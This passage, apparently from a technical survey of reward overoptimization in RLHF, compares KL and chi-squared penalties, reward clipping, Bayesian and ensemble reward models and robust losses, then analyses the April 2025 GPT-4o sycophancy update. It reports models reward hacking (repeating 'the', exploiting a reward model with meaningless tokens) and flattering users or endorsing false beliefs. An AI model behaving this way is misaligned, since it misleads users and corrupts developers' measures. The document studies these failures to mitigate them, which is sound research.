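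Later work has not changed this picture much for ordinary text. Zhang, Li and colleagues also describe open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the reward tail separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found that it varied widely. However, they scale rewards to between 0 and 1 and call a tail "heavy" when many responses score near the maximum. Their estimates show that a fixed selection rule may not suit every prompt, but do not measure the rare, extreme errors that make the KL penalty fail.

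The result was different when Zhang and colleagues attacked a reward model deliberately. They trained a small Qwen model to exploit a Skywork reward model with token sequences that didn't have to form meaningful text. Under the KL penalty, the scores developed a heavy upper tail. The Skywork score kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both scores rose and then leveled off.

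They saw the same contrast when they made the tails heavy artificially, by raising the proxy reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses and stretches the extremes. But all these runs used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL for the same policy. Part of the advantage may therefore come from a stronger penalty, which KL with a larger β could also provide.

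### Would training find such a policy?

The first theorem proves that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but a training algorithm has to find them by sampling. In the t^−3 example, the reference model produces an error above 100 once in a million responses and one above 10,000 once in a trillion. Kwa and colleagues think that training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case the true reward may rise too.

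In the discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a reader objected that developers should be able to spot the outliers, because a policy must encounter them during training to learn from them, and their scores would stand out. The researchers accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in their claim about detecting such a policy from its behavior. They still worried that future systems might work out how to get an extreme reward without first trying it in training.

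Training can easily find extreme errors if smaller errors lead to them step by step. Kwa and colleagues showed this by training Pythia 1B on a proxy reward, which was the sum of a reward model's score, treated as the true reward, and an artificial heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Each extra "the" raised the proxy reward, so training could reach extreme responses gradually instead of having to sample one by chance. They adjusted the penalty during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it repeated the word over and over, and the proxy reward passed a billion. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

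Selecting the best of n samples requires no training, but it can also fail when reward errors have heavy tails. In simulations, the true reward varied twice as much as an independent error in most settings. With a normal error, the true reward of the selected response kept rising up to 65,536 samples. With lognormal or t-distributed errors, which are heavy-tailed, it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples in five of six settings and then declined.

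### Choosing a penalty, or bounding the reward

No deployed reward model is strictly heavy-tailed, because a limited context length allows only finitely many inputs, so its scores have a maximum. But a single outlier can have much the same effect. Suppose one response in a million has an error of 10,000 and all others have none. Raising that response's probability to one in a thousand adds about 10 to the proxy reward, and increases the KL divergence by 0.006 and the chi-squared divergence by 0.5. With β = 1, both penalties are far too small to outweigh the gain. With β = 100, the chi-squared penalty is 50, which exceeds the gain, but the KL penalty is still only 0.6.

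A sample of 16,000 responses would probably miss that outlier, so finding light tails in a sample is weak grounds for relying on KL. Chi-squared is safer because it requires only a finite variance, and it also discourages responses that the data barely cover. A cap on the probability ratio requires even weaker assumptions and, as the researchers' post notes, still allows some true improvement when errors are heavy-tailed. Both methods also limit how much training can favor excellent responses that the reference model rarely produces.

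Developers can instead bound the reward, which in GVI terms changes the loss but not the penalty. If they clip scores between −5 and 5, the outlier, at a probability of one in a thousand, adds at most 0.005 to the average proxy reward. Clipping seems to sacrifice little in RLHF, because under Bradley–Terry a lead of 5 already means that 99.3% of raters prefer the response. It would be a worse idea where extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the limit.

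Clipping caps the gain, but a bad response can still score as high as a good one or higher. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty still multiplies the odds of a response at the upper limit over one that scores 0 by exp(50), whether or not the high score is correct.

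## Uncertain rewards: posteriors, ensembles and worst-case training

The policy step of RLHF treats the fitted reward as exact, no matter how few comparisons support it. Some methods instead use many possible reward functions, and either weight them by probability or train the policy for the worst case among them.

### A posterior over reward models

Nobody can compute an exact posterior over the weights of a large reward model. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, use the Laplace approximation, which puts a normal distribution around the fitted weights. They fit the reward model as usual, with a normal prior on its weights, and then measure how sharply the log posterior curves around the fit. If it curves sharply, a small change in the weights would explain the data much worse, so little uncertainty remains. The inverse of the curvature gives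 the covariance Σ of the normal distribution. To keep the computation small, they do this only for the LoRA weights, a small set of added parameters that developers train while leaving the original network fixed.

Yang and colleagues treat a response's reward as a linear function of the weights near their fitted values. If g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights and Σ is the covariance of the weights, the reward has variance Λ = gᵀΣg. They then subtract either k√Λ or kΛ from the fitted reward, where k sets the strength of the deduction.

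In the earlier example, where 8 of 10 raters preferred A and the reward difference had a standard normal prior, the approximation is centered on 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.57. With k = 1, the first kind of deduction reduces A's lead to 0.33. After 10,000 comparisons with the same split, the lead after the deduction is 1.36. The deduction is necessary because averaging over a posterior does not by itself make training cautious. A policy's expected reward depends only on the mean reward of each response, so the variance has no effect.

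Yang and colleagues tested the method on best-of-n sampling, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and a 70-million-parameter proxy trained on its labels. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary proxy, the gold score of the selected response eventually fell as n grew. Both deductions improved the gold score considerably, and deducting the variance perhaps worked slightly better. An ensemble of proxies also beat the single proxy by a wide margin, and applying the Laplace approximation to each member improved the ensemble further. In their example of long RLHF training with an unprotected proxy, a model answered a question about charitable companies by repeating phrases like "ensure quality and quality", which the proxy scored at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9.

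### Confidence in a wrong model

A posterior describes uncertainty about which of the allowed reward functions is right, but not the possibility that all of them are wrong. In the earlier example of an interface that reverses one choice in ten, Bradley–Terry fits best at a reward difference of 0.80 per step, although the true difference is 1.10. The average log loss is only 0.0138 higher at 1.10 than at 0.80, but log likelihoods add up, so n comparisons favor 0.80 by a factor of about exp(0.0138n). This is 4 after 100 comparisons and about a million after 1,000. By then the posterior's standard deviation is only 0.055, so a deduction for uncertainty would be almost zero, even though the true difference is more than five standard deviations from the posterior's center.

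Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. In the optimization form of Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to multiplying the KL penalty by 1/η. With η = 0.1, a thousand comparisons count as a hundred, so the factor falls back to 4 and the standard deviation rises to 0.17. But the center stays at 0.80, and after 10,000 comparisons the factor is again about a million. To keep 1.10 plausible as the number of comparisons n grows, a developer would have to lower η in proportion to 1/n, and the posterior would then never become more certain. Tempering also discounts correct and reversed choices equally, whereas the density power loss discounts choices to which the model assigns low probability.

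Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put an adjustable weight on the penalty of a Bayesian reward model. Their model reads up to 16 example comparisons in its prompt, infers what kind of answer the examples favor, and then judges a new pair. It outputs a distribution q over the probability z that the chosen response wins. The training loss for each pair is

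−E_q[log z] + (λ/N) KL(q ‖ uniform)

where N is the number of examples in the prompt and λ is a constant. If the model can fit each pair freely, the mean of q settles at (1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ). With λ = 1, this is 0.67 for one example and 0.94 for 16, whereas the ordinary log loss would push the probability to 1.

Hong and colleagues present this limit as protection against overoptimization. It keeps the fitted reward differences finite, but it is the same for a flipped label as for a correct one, and it rises with the number of examples whether or not they agree. With λ = 1 and one example, the loss is the ordinary Bayesian one. With more examples, the penalty is weaker than Bayes' rule prescribes, which is the reverse of tempering. The examples themselves clearly help, since accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as their number grew.

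### Ensembles that share their errors

An ensemble is a cruder way to represent uncertainty. Developers train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that the models make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this by pretraining five T5 language models at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, and fine-tuning each one five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when picking the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time.

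Ensembles of five did better than single models, especially if the members had different pretraining seeds. When the largest reward models selected summaries of Reddit posts, a still larger reward model preferred the selected summary to the starting model's in these shares of cases:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90% |

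The method of combining the members' scores made little difference. Subtracting the scores' standard deviation from their mean was only slightly better than using the mean alone in some settings, and no better in others.

The ensembles failed where all members made the same mistake. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the dialogue data were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about borderline responses but extrapolate in the same direction on responses far from the training data. A rule that lowers the reward when members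 disagree then has no effect on those distant responses.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains both results theoretically. If the ensemble members' errors are unbiased, a policy trained on their average reward approaches the one trained on the true reward as the ensemble grows, but the reward hacking persists if the members share errors. For example, if each member's error is a common bias of 0.5 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 25 members cuts the noise to 0.2 but leaves the bias at 0.5.

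Researchers have since reduced the computational overhead of ensembles, for example by giving one network several output heads or by averaging the weights of several models. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that ensembles still often add overhead during training or inference. Many of the reductions also come from sharing a pretrained network, which removes the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

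### The KL penalty as an adversary

Worst-case methods replace probabilities with a set of possibilities and train for the worst one in the set. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that KL-regularized training already does this. Imagine an adversary who sees the policy and subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each response, where a negative Δ raises the reward. The adversary may choose any Δ that satisfies

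E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1

The bound used earlier for reward errors, with Δ as the error and 1/β in place of a, gives

E_π[Δ] ≤ β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)]

Under the constraint, the last term is at most zero, so the adversary can never take away more than the KL penalty. Choosing Δ = β log(π/π_ref) takes away exactly that much. This choice is allowed, because the average of exp(Δ/β) under π_ref is then the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1. Therefore

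E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min over allowed Δ of E_π[r − Δ]

If the true reward is r − Δ for any allowed Δ, the policy's average true reward is at least its penalized proxy reward.

In the earlier case with π_ref = (0.7, 0.3), proxy rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 1, the adversary responds best to the trained policy by raising the first reward by 0.42 and lowering the second by 0.58. Both responses then have a reward of 0.42, which is also the value of the penalized objective. Brekelmans and colleagues call this indifference, and it holds for every response under the optimal KL policy. The guarantee is therefore modest, because in the worst case all responses are equally good and training neither helps nor harms. With β = 0.1, the adversary can lower the second reward by only 0.12.

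Brekelmans and colleagues extend the argument to a family of divergences that includes chi-squared. For chi-squared, we can let the adversary choose any Δ with

E_ref[Δ] + Var_ref(Δ)/(2β) ≤ 0

To see why, let m be the average of Δ under π_ref and w = π/π_ref. Then

E_π[Δ] = m + E_ref[(w − 1)(Δ − m)]

The product inside the average is at most (β/2)(w − 1)² + (Δ − m)²/(2β). The first part averages to the chi-squared penalty, and the constraint cancels the rest. (The full set is slightly larger, because probabilities cannot be negative.)

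In both sets, the reward model may overrate some responses only if it underrates others. The KL set limits the average exponential of the overestimate, and the chi-squared set limits its variance. This is the same difference in moment conditions that mattered for heavy-tailed errors. The table shows, for β = 0.1, how far the model may overrate one response if it underrates all others by 0.01.

| Probability of the response under π_ref | KL | Chi-squared |
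|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.69 | 4.4 |
| 1 in a million | 1.15 | 45 |

The chi-squared penalty allows for enormous errors on rare responses, but the KL penalty does not. Both allow for equally small errors on a response that the reference model gives half the time.

The variance deduction of Yang and colleagues can be derived from a similar adversary. Suppose the adversary can replace the posterior over a response's reward with any other distribution, and picks the one that minimizes expected reward plus c times the KL divergence from the posterior. If the posterior is normal with mean r and variance Λ, the minimum is r − Λ/(2c). Subtracting kΛ from the mean therefore gives the worst case over beliefs when c = 1/(2k).

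### Worst cases over the data

Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the loss under the worst distribution near the recorded data. With a penalty of c per unit of KL divergence from the data distribution, the worst case weights each record in proportion to exp(loss/c). With c = 1 and the DPO loss, a recorded choice with probability 0.1 under the model gets nine times the weight of one with probability 0.9. This helps if the surprising choices are correct labels on neglected kinds of prompts, but it is harmful if they are flipped labels, which tend to have the highest losses.

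Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, count Dr. DPO among the worst-case methods, with a set based on KL divergence. But the loss that Dr. DPO minimizes is

−c log E[exp(−loss/c)]

which weights each record by exp(−loss/c). The surprising choice now gets one ninth of the weight of the expected one. Mathematically, this is the *best* case near the data, and it is why Dr. DPO tolerates flipped labels. In this respect it resembles the robust losses of statistics more than worst-case training.

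Kim and colleagues object that an adversary who can change the whole dataset may concentrate on very unlikely prompts and responses. Their method, DPO-PRO, lets the adversary change only the preference probabilities. If a share p of raters chose response A, the adversary may replace p with any p′ that satisfies

(p′ − p)²/(p(1 − p)) ≤ ρ

This is a chi-squared ball around each recorded preference. The worst p′ is √(ρp(1 − p)) away from p, in the direction that contradicts the model's current ranking, so the method adds almost no computation.

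For a pair that the model can fit freely, DPO-PRO pulls the learned preference toward 0.5. With ρ = 0.1, a recorded preference of 0.74 becomes 0.60. A recorded preference between 0.5 and about 0.65 becomes exactly 0.5, because the adversary can turn the majority against whichever response the model favors. DPO-PRO therefore ignores the weak preferences that Hölder-DPO turns into certainties.

The ball shrinks to a point when p is 0 or 1, so DPO-PRO is identical to DPO on pairs with a single label. To make the two differ, developers need several votes per pair, scores from a reward model, or repeated judgments from a language model. Alternatively, they can smooth single labels by replacing 1 with a slightly lower number.

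Kim and colleagues tested the method on the UltraFeedback dataset and on a public health task. In the public health task, a language model writes reward functions that determine which participants in a maternal health program should get a phone call from a health worker. The table gives win rates for different shares of flipped preferences, with ρ = 0.1. A reward model judged the UltraFeedback results, and GPT-4o-mini judged the public health results.

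| Method | UltraFeedback, none | 30% | 60% | Health task, none | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% | 40.0% | 54.8% |
| DPO-PRO | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% | 35.3% | 63.9% |

With no flipped labels, DPO-PRO's caution lowered its score on the health task by about 20 points. On UltraFeedback, also with no flipped labels, DPO-PRO with a smaller ball (ρ = 0.008) scored 32.6% and beat DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, both DPO and Dr. DPO scored higher than all three versions of DPO-PRO, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO wins on the reward-model measures at every noise level.

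DPO-PRO's lead with 60% of preferences flipped is weak evidence of robustness. When more than half are flipped, the recorded majority is wrong on every pair, so a method that learns less from the data will do less damage. The health results are also odd, since DPO-PRO did far better with flipped preferences than without. Noise is unlikely to have helped that much, so these win rates are probably imprecise.

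### Regret instead of value

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that the usual worst case is too pessimistic. They define a set of possible rewards with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Since only mean rewards affect a policy's expected reward, this reduces to letting the adversary change the rewards of the responses to each prompt by a total of at most b.

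If the policy maximizes its worst-case *value*, the adversary takes b away from its most probable response. The objective becomes

E_π[r] − b × (largest probability in π)

This discourages the policy from concentrating on any response, good or bad. Wang and colleagues minimize worst-case *regret* instead, which is the gap between the policy and the best policy for the same altered rewards. The adversary then does most damage by raising the reward of a response that the policy neglects, and the regret is

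b + max over y of [r(y) − b π(y)] − E_π[r]

Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and b = 0.5. The best policy for worst-case value gives the first two responses equal probability, even though the proxy ranks the first higher. The best policy for regret gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the value policy's.

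As b grows, the regret policy approaches a uniform distribution over all possible responses. A language model with that policy would produce mostly gibberish, whereas a growing KL penalty leads back to the reference model. The practical algorithm avoids this because it only considers responses that the current policy has sampled. It adds a bonus for those with a high proxy reward and a low probability. It also increases the budget as the policy moves away from the reference model, but it uses no KL penalty.

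Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a proxy that agreed with a larger, separate reward model on 85.7% of pairs. They treated the larger model's score as the gold reward and report the highest average gain that each method reached over five runs:

| Method | Peak gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm | 1.20 |
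| Ensemble with a deduction for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The value-based method peaked far below ordinary GRPO, so here its caution did more harm than the overoptimization it was supposed to prevent. However, the regret result depends on information that a real project would lack, because Wang and colleagues used a gold reward model to set the initial budget and a stronger reward model to tune the other settings. A team with such a model could train on it directly.

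### Averages, worst cases and bounded influence

Robust losses offer a third kind of guarantee, which concerns single records instead of beliefs or sets.

| Guarantee | What it limits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average over beliefs | Expected loss under the posterior | The likelihood is right and the prior is reasonable |
| Worst case over a set | Loss for every possibility in the set | The truth is in the set |
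| Bounded influence | How far one record can move the fit | Bad records are a minority and look improbable |

In the earlier example, the true preference for A is 90%, but 20% of labels are flipped, so 74 of 100 recorded choices favor A. A Bradley–Terry posterior is centered on a reward difference of 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.23, which puts the true difference of 2.20 five standard deviations away. DPO-PRO's ball with ρ = 0.1 runs from 0.60 to 0.88 and just excludes the true preference of 0.9. With ρ = 0.14, the ball contains the true preference and the worst-case guarantee holds, but the learned preference falls to 0.58, which is further from the truth than the recorded 0.74.

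A robust loss cannot help on this pair alone either. But if other comparisons make the flipped votes improbable, it can move the estimate closer to the truth. Neither of the other two approaches is designed to do that when the likelihood is wrong.

The three approaches can also work together because they apply to different steps. Developers could fit the reward with a robust loss, use a posterior or an ensemble to find responses that the data barely cover, and limit the remaining damage with a penalty in the policy step. But if most raters prefer a common kind of bad answer, the first two approaches will miss the error, since the mistaken labels are neither improbable nor scarce.

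The penalty can cover such an error only if it is strong enough to also weaken the effect of real reward differences. Under the KL constraint, the reward model can overrate a response with reference probability p by at most β log(1/p), however much it underrates the others. To cover an overestimate of 0.5 on a response that the reference model gives half the time, β must be at least 0.72. With β at 0.72, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of a response by only four, whether or not the advantage is real.

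## A bias that raters share: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people. Researchers call this sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. A taste for flattery is harder to deal with than flipped labels or guessed rewards because many raters share it and flattering responses are common. Flipped labels, by contrast, are scattered, and guessed rewards mostly affect unfamiliar responses.

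### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail about the training.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and data freshness, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because they sometimes favor agreeable answers.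 Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we don't know how much of the shift the ratings caused.

OpenAI's offline tests looked good before launch. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions, and those users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-launch evaluations measured it. The company decided to trust the users' reactions and later described that decision as a mistake.

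The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measure much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. If users overrate flattery, a flattering model earns a high reward in training and then passes the test for the same reason.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behavior problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

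### Do raters prefer agreement?

The idea that human feedback rewards sycophancy predates the incident. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *ELEPHANT* (2025) looked at 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred responses were more emotionally validating and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

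But agreeing with the user is often right, so a preference for agreement is not necessarily a bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted agreement from bias by having a language model judge how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who compare models online, and Community Alignment collects ratings from annotators in five countries.

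| User's claim | Anthropic's dialogue data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it comes from cases where agreeing was appropriate. But a reward model trained on those cases may still learn to favor agreement in general, including agreement with invalid claims. The last row also shows that the bias depends heavily on who the raters are and how they rate.

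Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest one reason for such differences. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. Chatbot Arena's last figure fits this conjecture, although the datasets differ in many other ways. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts.

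Experiments with users suggest that people dislike being corrected. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy above agreement, two were instructed to be agreeable to different degrees, and the default had no such instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer to factual questions, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most agreeable version 8.7%. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and in another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The two agreeable versions did not score significantly higher than the default, but with only about 50 people per version, each study could have missed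 a small difference.

The strongest evidence against blaming preferences for sycophancy comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. Before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Preference training for all three models used DPO or a related method, so the study is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning on users' ratings, the method OpenAI described.

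If Yang and colleagues are right, much of the sycophancy is already in the reference model, and a stronger penalty preserves it.

### How training amplifies a spurious reward

Shapira and colleagues worked out when KL-regularized RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let p be the share of the reference model's responses that agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the average over the others. Training then changes the share of agreeing responses by

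p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all responses. The change is positive exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. It is close to zero if the reference model almost always agrees or almost never does, because training can only reweight responses that the model already produces.

For weak training, the sign depends only on which group of responses has the higher average reward. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average log odds of their choices between an agreeing response and a correcting one determine which group that is. Agreement can therefore win a majority in most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. For example, if 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% do in the tenth, the average log odds of choosing agreement are −0.09, so the reward favors correction.

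To see how often real reward models favor agreement, the researchers took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, choosing the best of n responses made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

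Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats spurious rewards in general. He writes the learned reward as a weighted sum of a response's true quality and a spurious feature that raters also reward. Training on this sum favors responses with a high total, whichever part it comes from, and as β falls the spurious part can come to dominate the choice. In his example, quality has a weight of 0.6 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.4:

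| Response | Probability under π_ref | Quality | Spurious feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the average quality is 0.74, and higher rewards tend to go with higher quality. As β decreases, average quality first rises, to 0.82 at β = 0.1 and 0.85 at β = 0.02. It drops below its starting value only when β is less than about 0.008, and falls to 0.4 as β goes to zero and the policy gives only C. The KL penalty works well here because C, the bad response, is rare and its reward is only slightly higher than A's.

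### Why no penalty corrects a common bias

Flattery is fairly common, so suppose that 20% of the reference model's responses flatter the user. Suppose also that flattery lowers a response's true reward by 0.5, but that raters' liking for it adds 1 to the learned reward. The learned reward of a flattering response is then 0.5 higher than that of a frank one. The table shows how often the trained model flatters.

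| Penalty and reward | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL, learned reward | 40% | 97% |
| Chi-squared, learned reward | 36% | 100% |
| KL, true reward | 8% | 0.2% |
| Chi-squared, true reward | 4% | 0% |

Chi-squared does slightly better than KL at the higher β and slightly worse at the lower one. It helps by restraining responses that the reference model rarely gives, and these make up a fifth of the total.

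No penalty that is zero at the reference model and never negative can push flattery below the reference model's 20%, whatever the value of β. Because the reference model incurs no penalty, the best policy must have an average learned reward at least as high. In this example, that average is 0.5 times the share of flattering responses, so the share cannot fall. The penalty only controls how far the model moves in the direction set by the reward. A very large β keeps flattery near 20%, but it holds back real improvements just as much.

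### Why robust losses keep the bias

Under Bradley–Terry, raters with the bias choose a flattering response over a frank one 62% of the time, compared with 38% for raters without it. A robust loss discounts choices that have low probability under the model, and once the model has fitted these data, those are the choices of the frank response. With γ = 2, the weighting in the density power loss gives a choice of the flattering response 2.7 times the weight of a choice of the frank one. The second term of the exact loss offsets this weighting, so the fitted probability is 62%, the same as with the log loss.

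Losses designed for flipped labels make the bias worse because they strengthen the majority preference. If a developer assumes that 20% of labels are flipped, the unbiased loss raises the preference for flattery from 62% to 70%, ROPO raises it to 91%, and Hölder-DPO raises it to 100%. Ensembles do not reveal the bias, because members trained on the same raters' labels share it.

Two different situations give every comparison here the same probability. In one, flattery lowers the true reward by 0.5 and raters' bias adds 1. In the other, flattery raises the true reward by 0.5 and raters have no bias. No loss, prior or amount of comparison data can tell these situations apart. A remedy needs information from outside the comparisons, and it depends on an assumption about that information.

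### Modeling the bias explicitly

If developers know what the bias looks like, they can subtract it. Let A(x, y) be 1 if a response agrees with a false belief in the prompt and 0 otherwise. Shapira and colleagues replace the reward r by r − λA and derive the smallest λ that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

λ = β log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. They prove that the resulting policy is the closest one to the ordinary RLHF policy, in KL divergence, that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the reference model.

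In the flattery example, where A marks flattery, λ is 0.5 at every β, and the trained model flatters 20% of the time. Reaching the 8% that the true reward would give at β = 0.5 requires λ = 1, the full size of the bias. The learned reward determines the correction of 0.5 but not the size of the bias.

This remedy assumes that developers can detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. The second is hard, because a model that could always identify false beliefs would already contain much of the information missing from the reward. If developers can't tell which beliefs are false, the correction also penalizes agreement with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will be noisy and that training may exploit its errors. They did not test their correction in training, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced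 sycophancy in best-of-n sampling.

OpenAI later used a similar approach for GPT-5, scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. This is the best evidence that an explicit correction works at scale, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. If a similar grader produced both the training signal and the test scores, the tests would also miss any flattery the grader does not recognize.

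Developers can also correct the preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a method for countering biases toward features such as jargon and vagueness. It selects pairs in which neither response has the unwanted feature, then has a language model rewrite the rejected response to include it. The altered pairs give the reward model examples in which a response has the feature and still loses. The method assumes that developers can name the feature in advance and that adding it changes nothing else that matters.

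### A second source with different errors

Another option is to collect feedback from people or systems that do not share the bias. The gap between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment on invalid moral claims suggests that such sources exist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of annotators. They also recommend checking and reweighting the data so that it does not reward agreement where users need correction.

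If a second source disagrees with the first, developers can tell that something is wrong but not which source is at fault. Suppose the true reward difference between a flattering and a frank response is r, and the two sources give r + b₁ and r + b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are their biases. Subtracting one from the other gives b₁ − b₂, which doesn't determine either bias. To recover r, developers have to know that a particular source is unbiased, or have some cases where they know the right answer.

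Even a perfect second source corrects the bias only if it has enough weight. In the flattery example, if the unbiased source gets a share w of the total weight and the biased raters get the rest, the combined reward for flattery is 0.5 − w, so flattery keeps growing as long as w is below 0.5. OpenAI explained the April update in a similar way, saying that new signals had diluted one that restrained sycophancy.

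In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) simulate a second source of feedback. Their method, PlurPO, is for personal advice, where an answer affects people other than the user. Given a description of a conflict, a frozen copy of the model lists the people involved and judges whether each would accept or veto each candidate response. Training then favors responses that everyone accepts over those that someone vetoes. For example, if a researcher asks about letting an AI write their conference reviews, the simulated people include those whose papers are under review.

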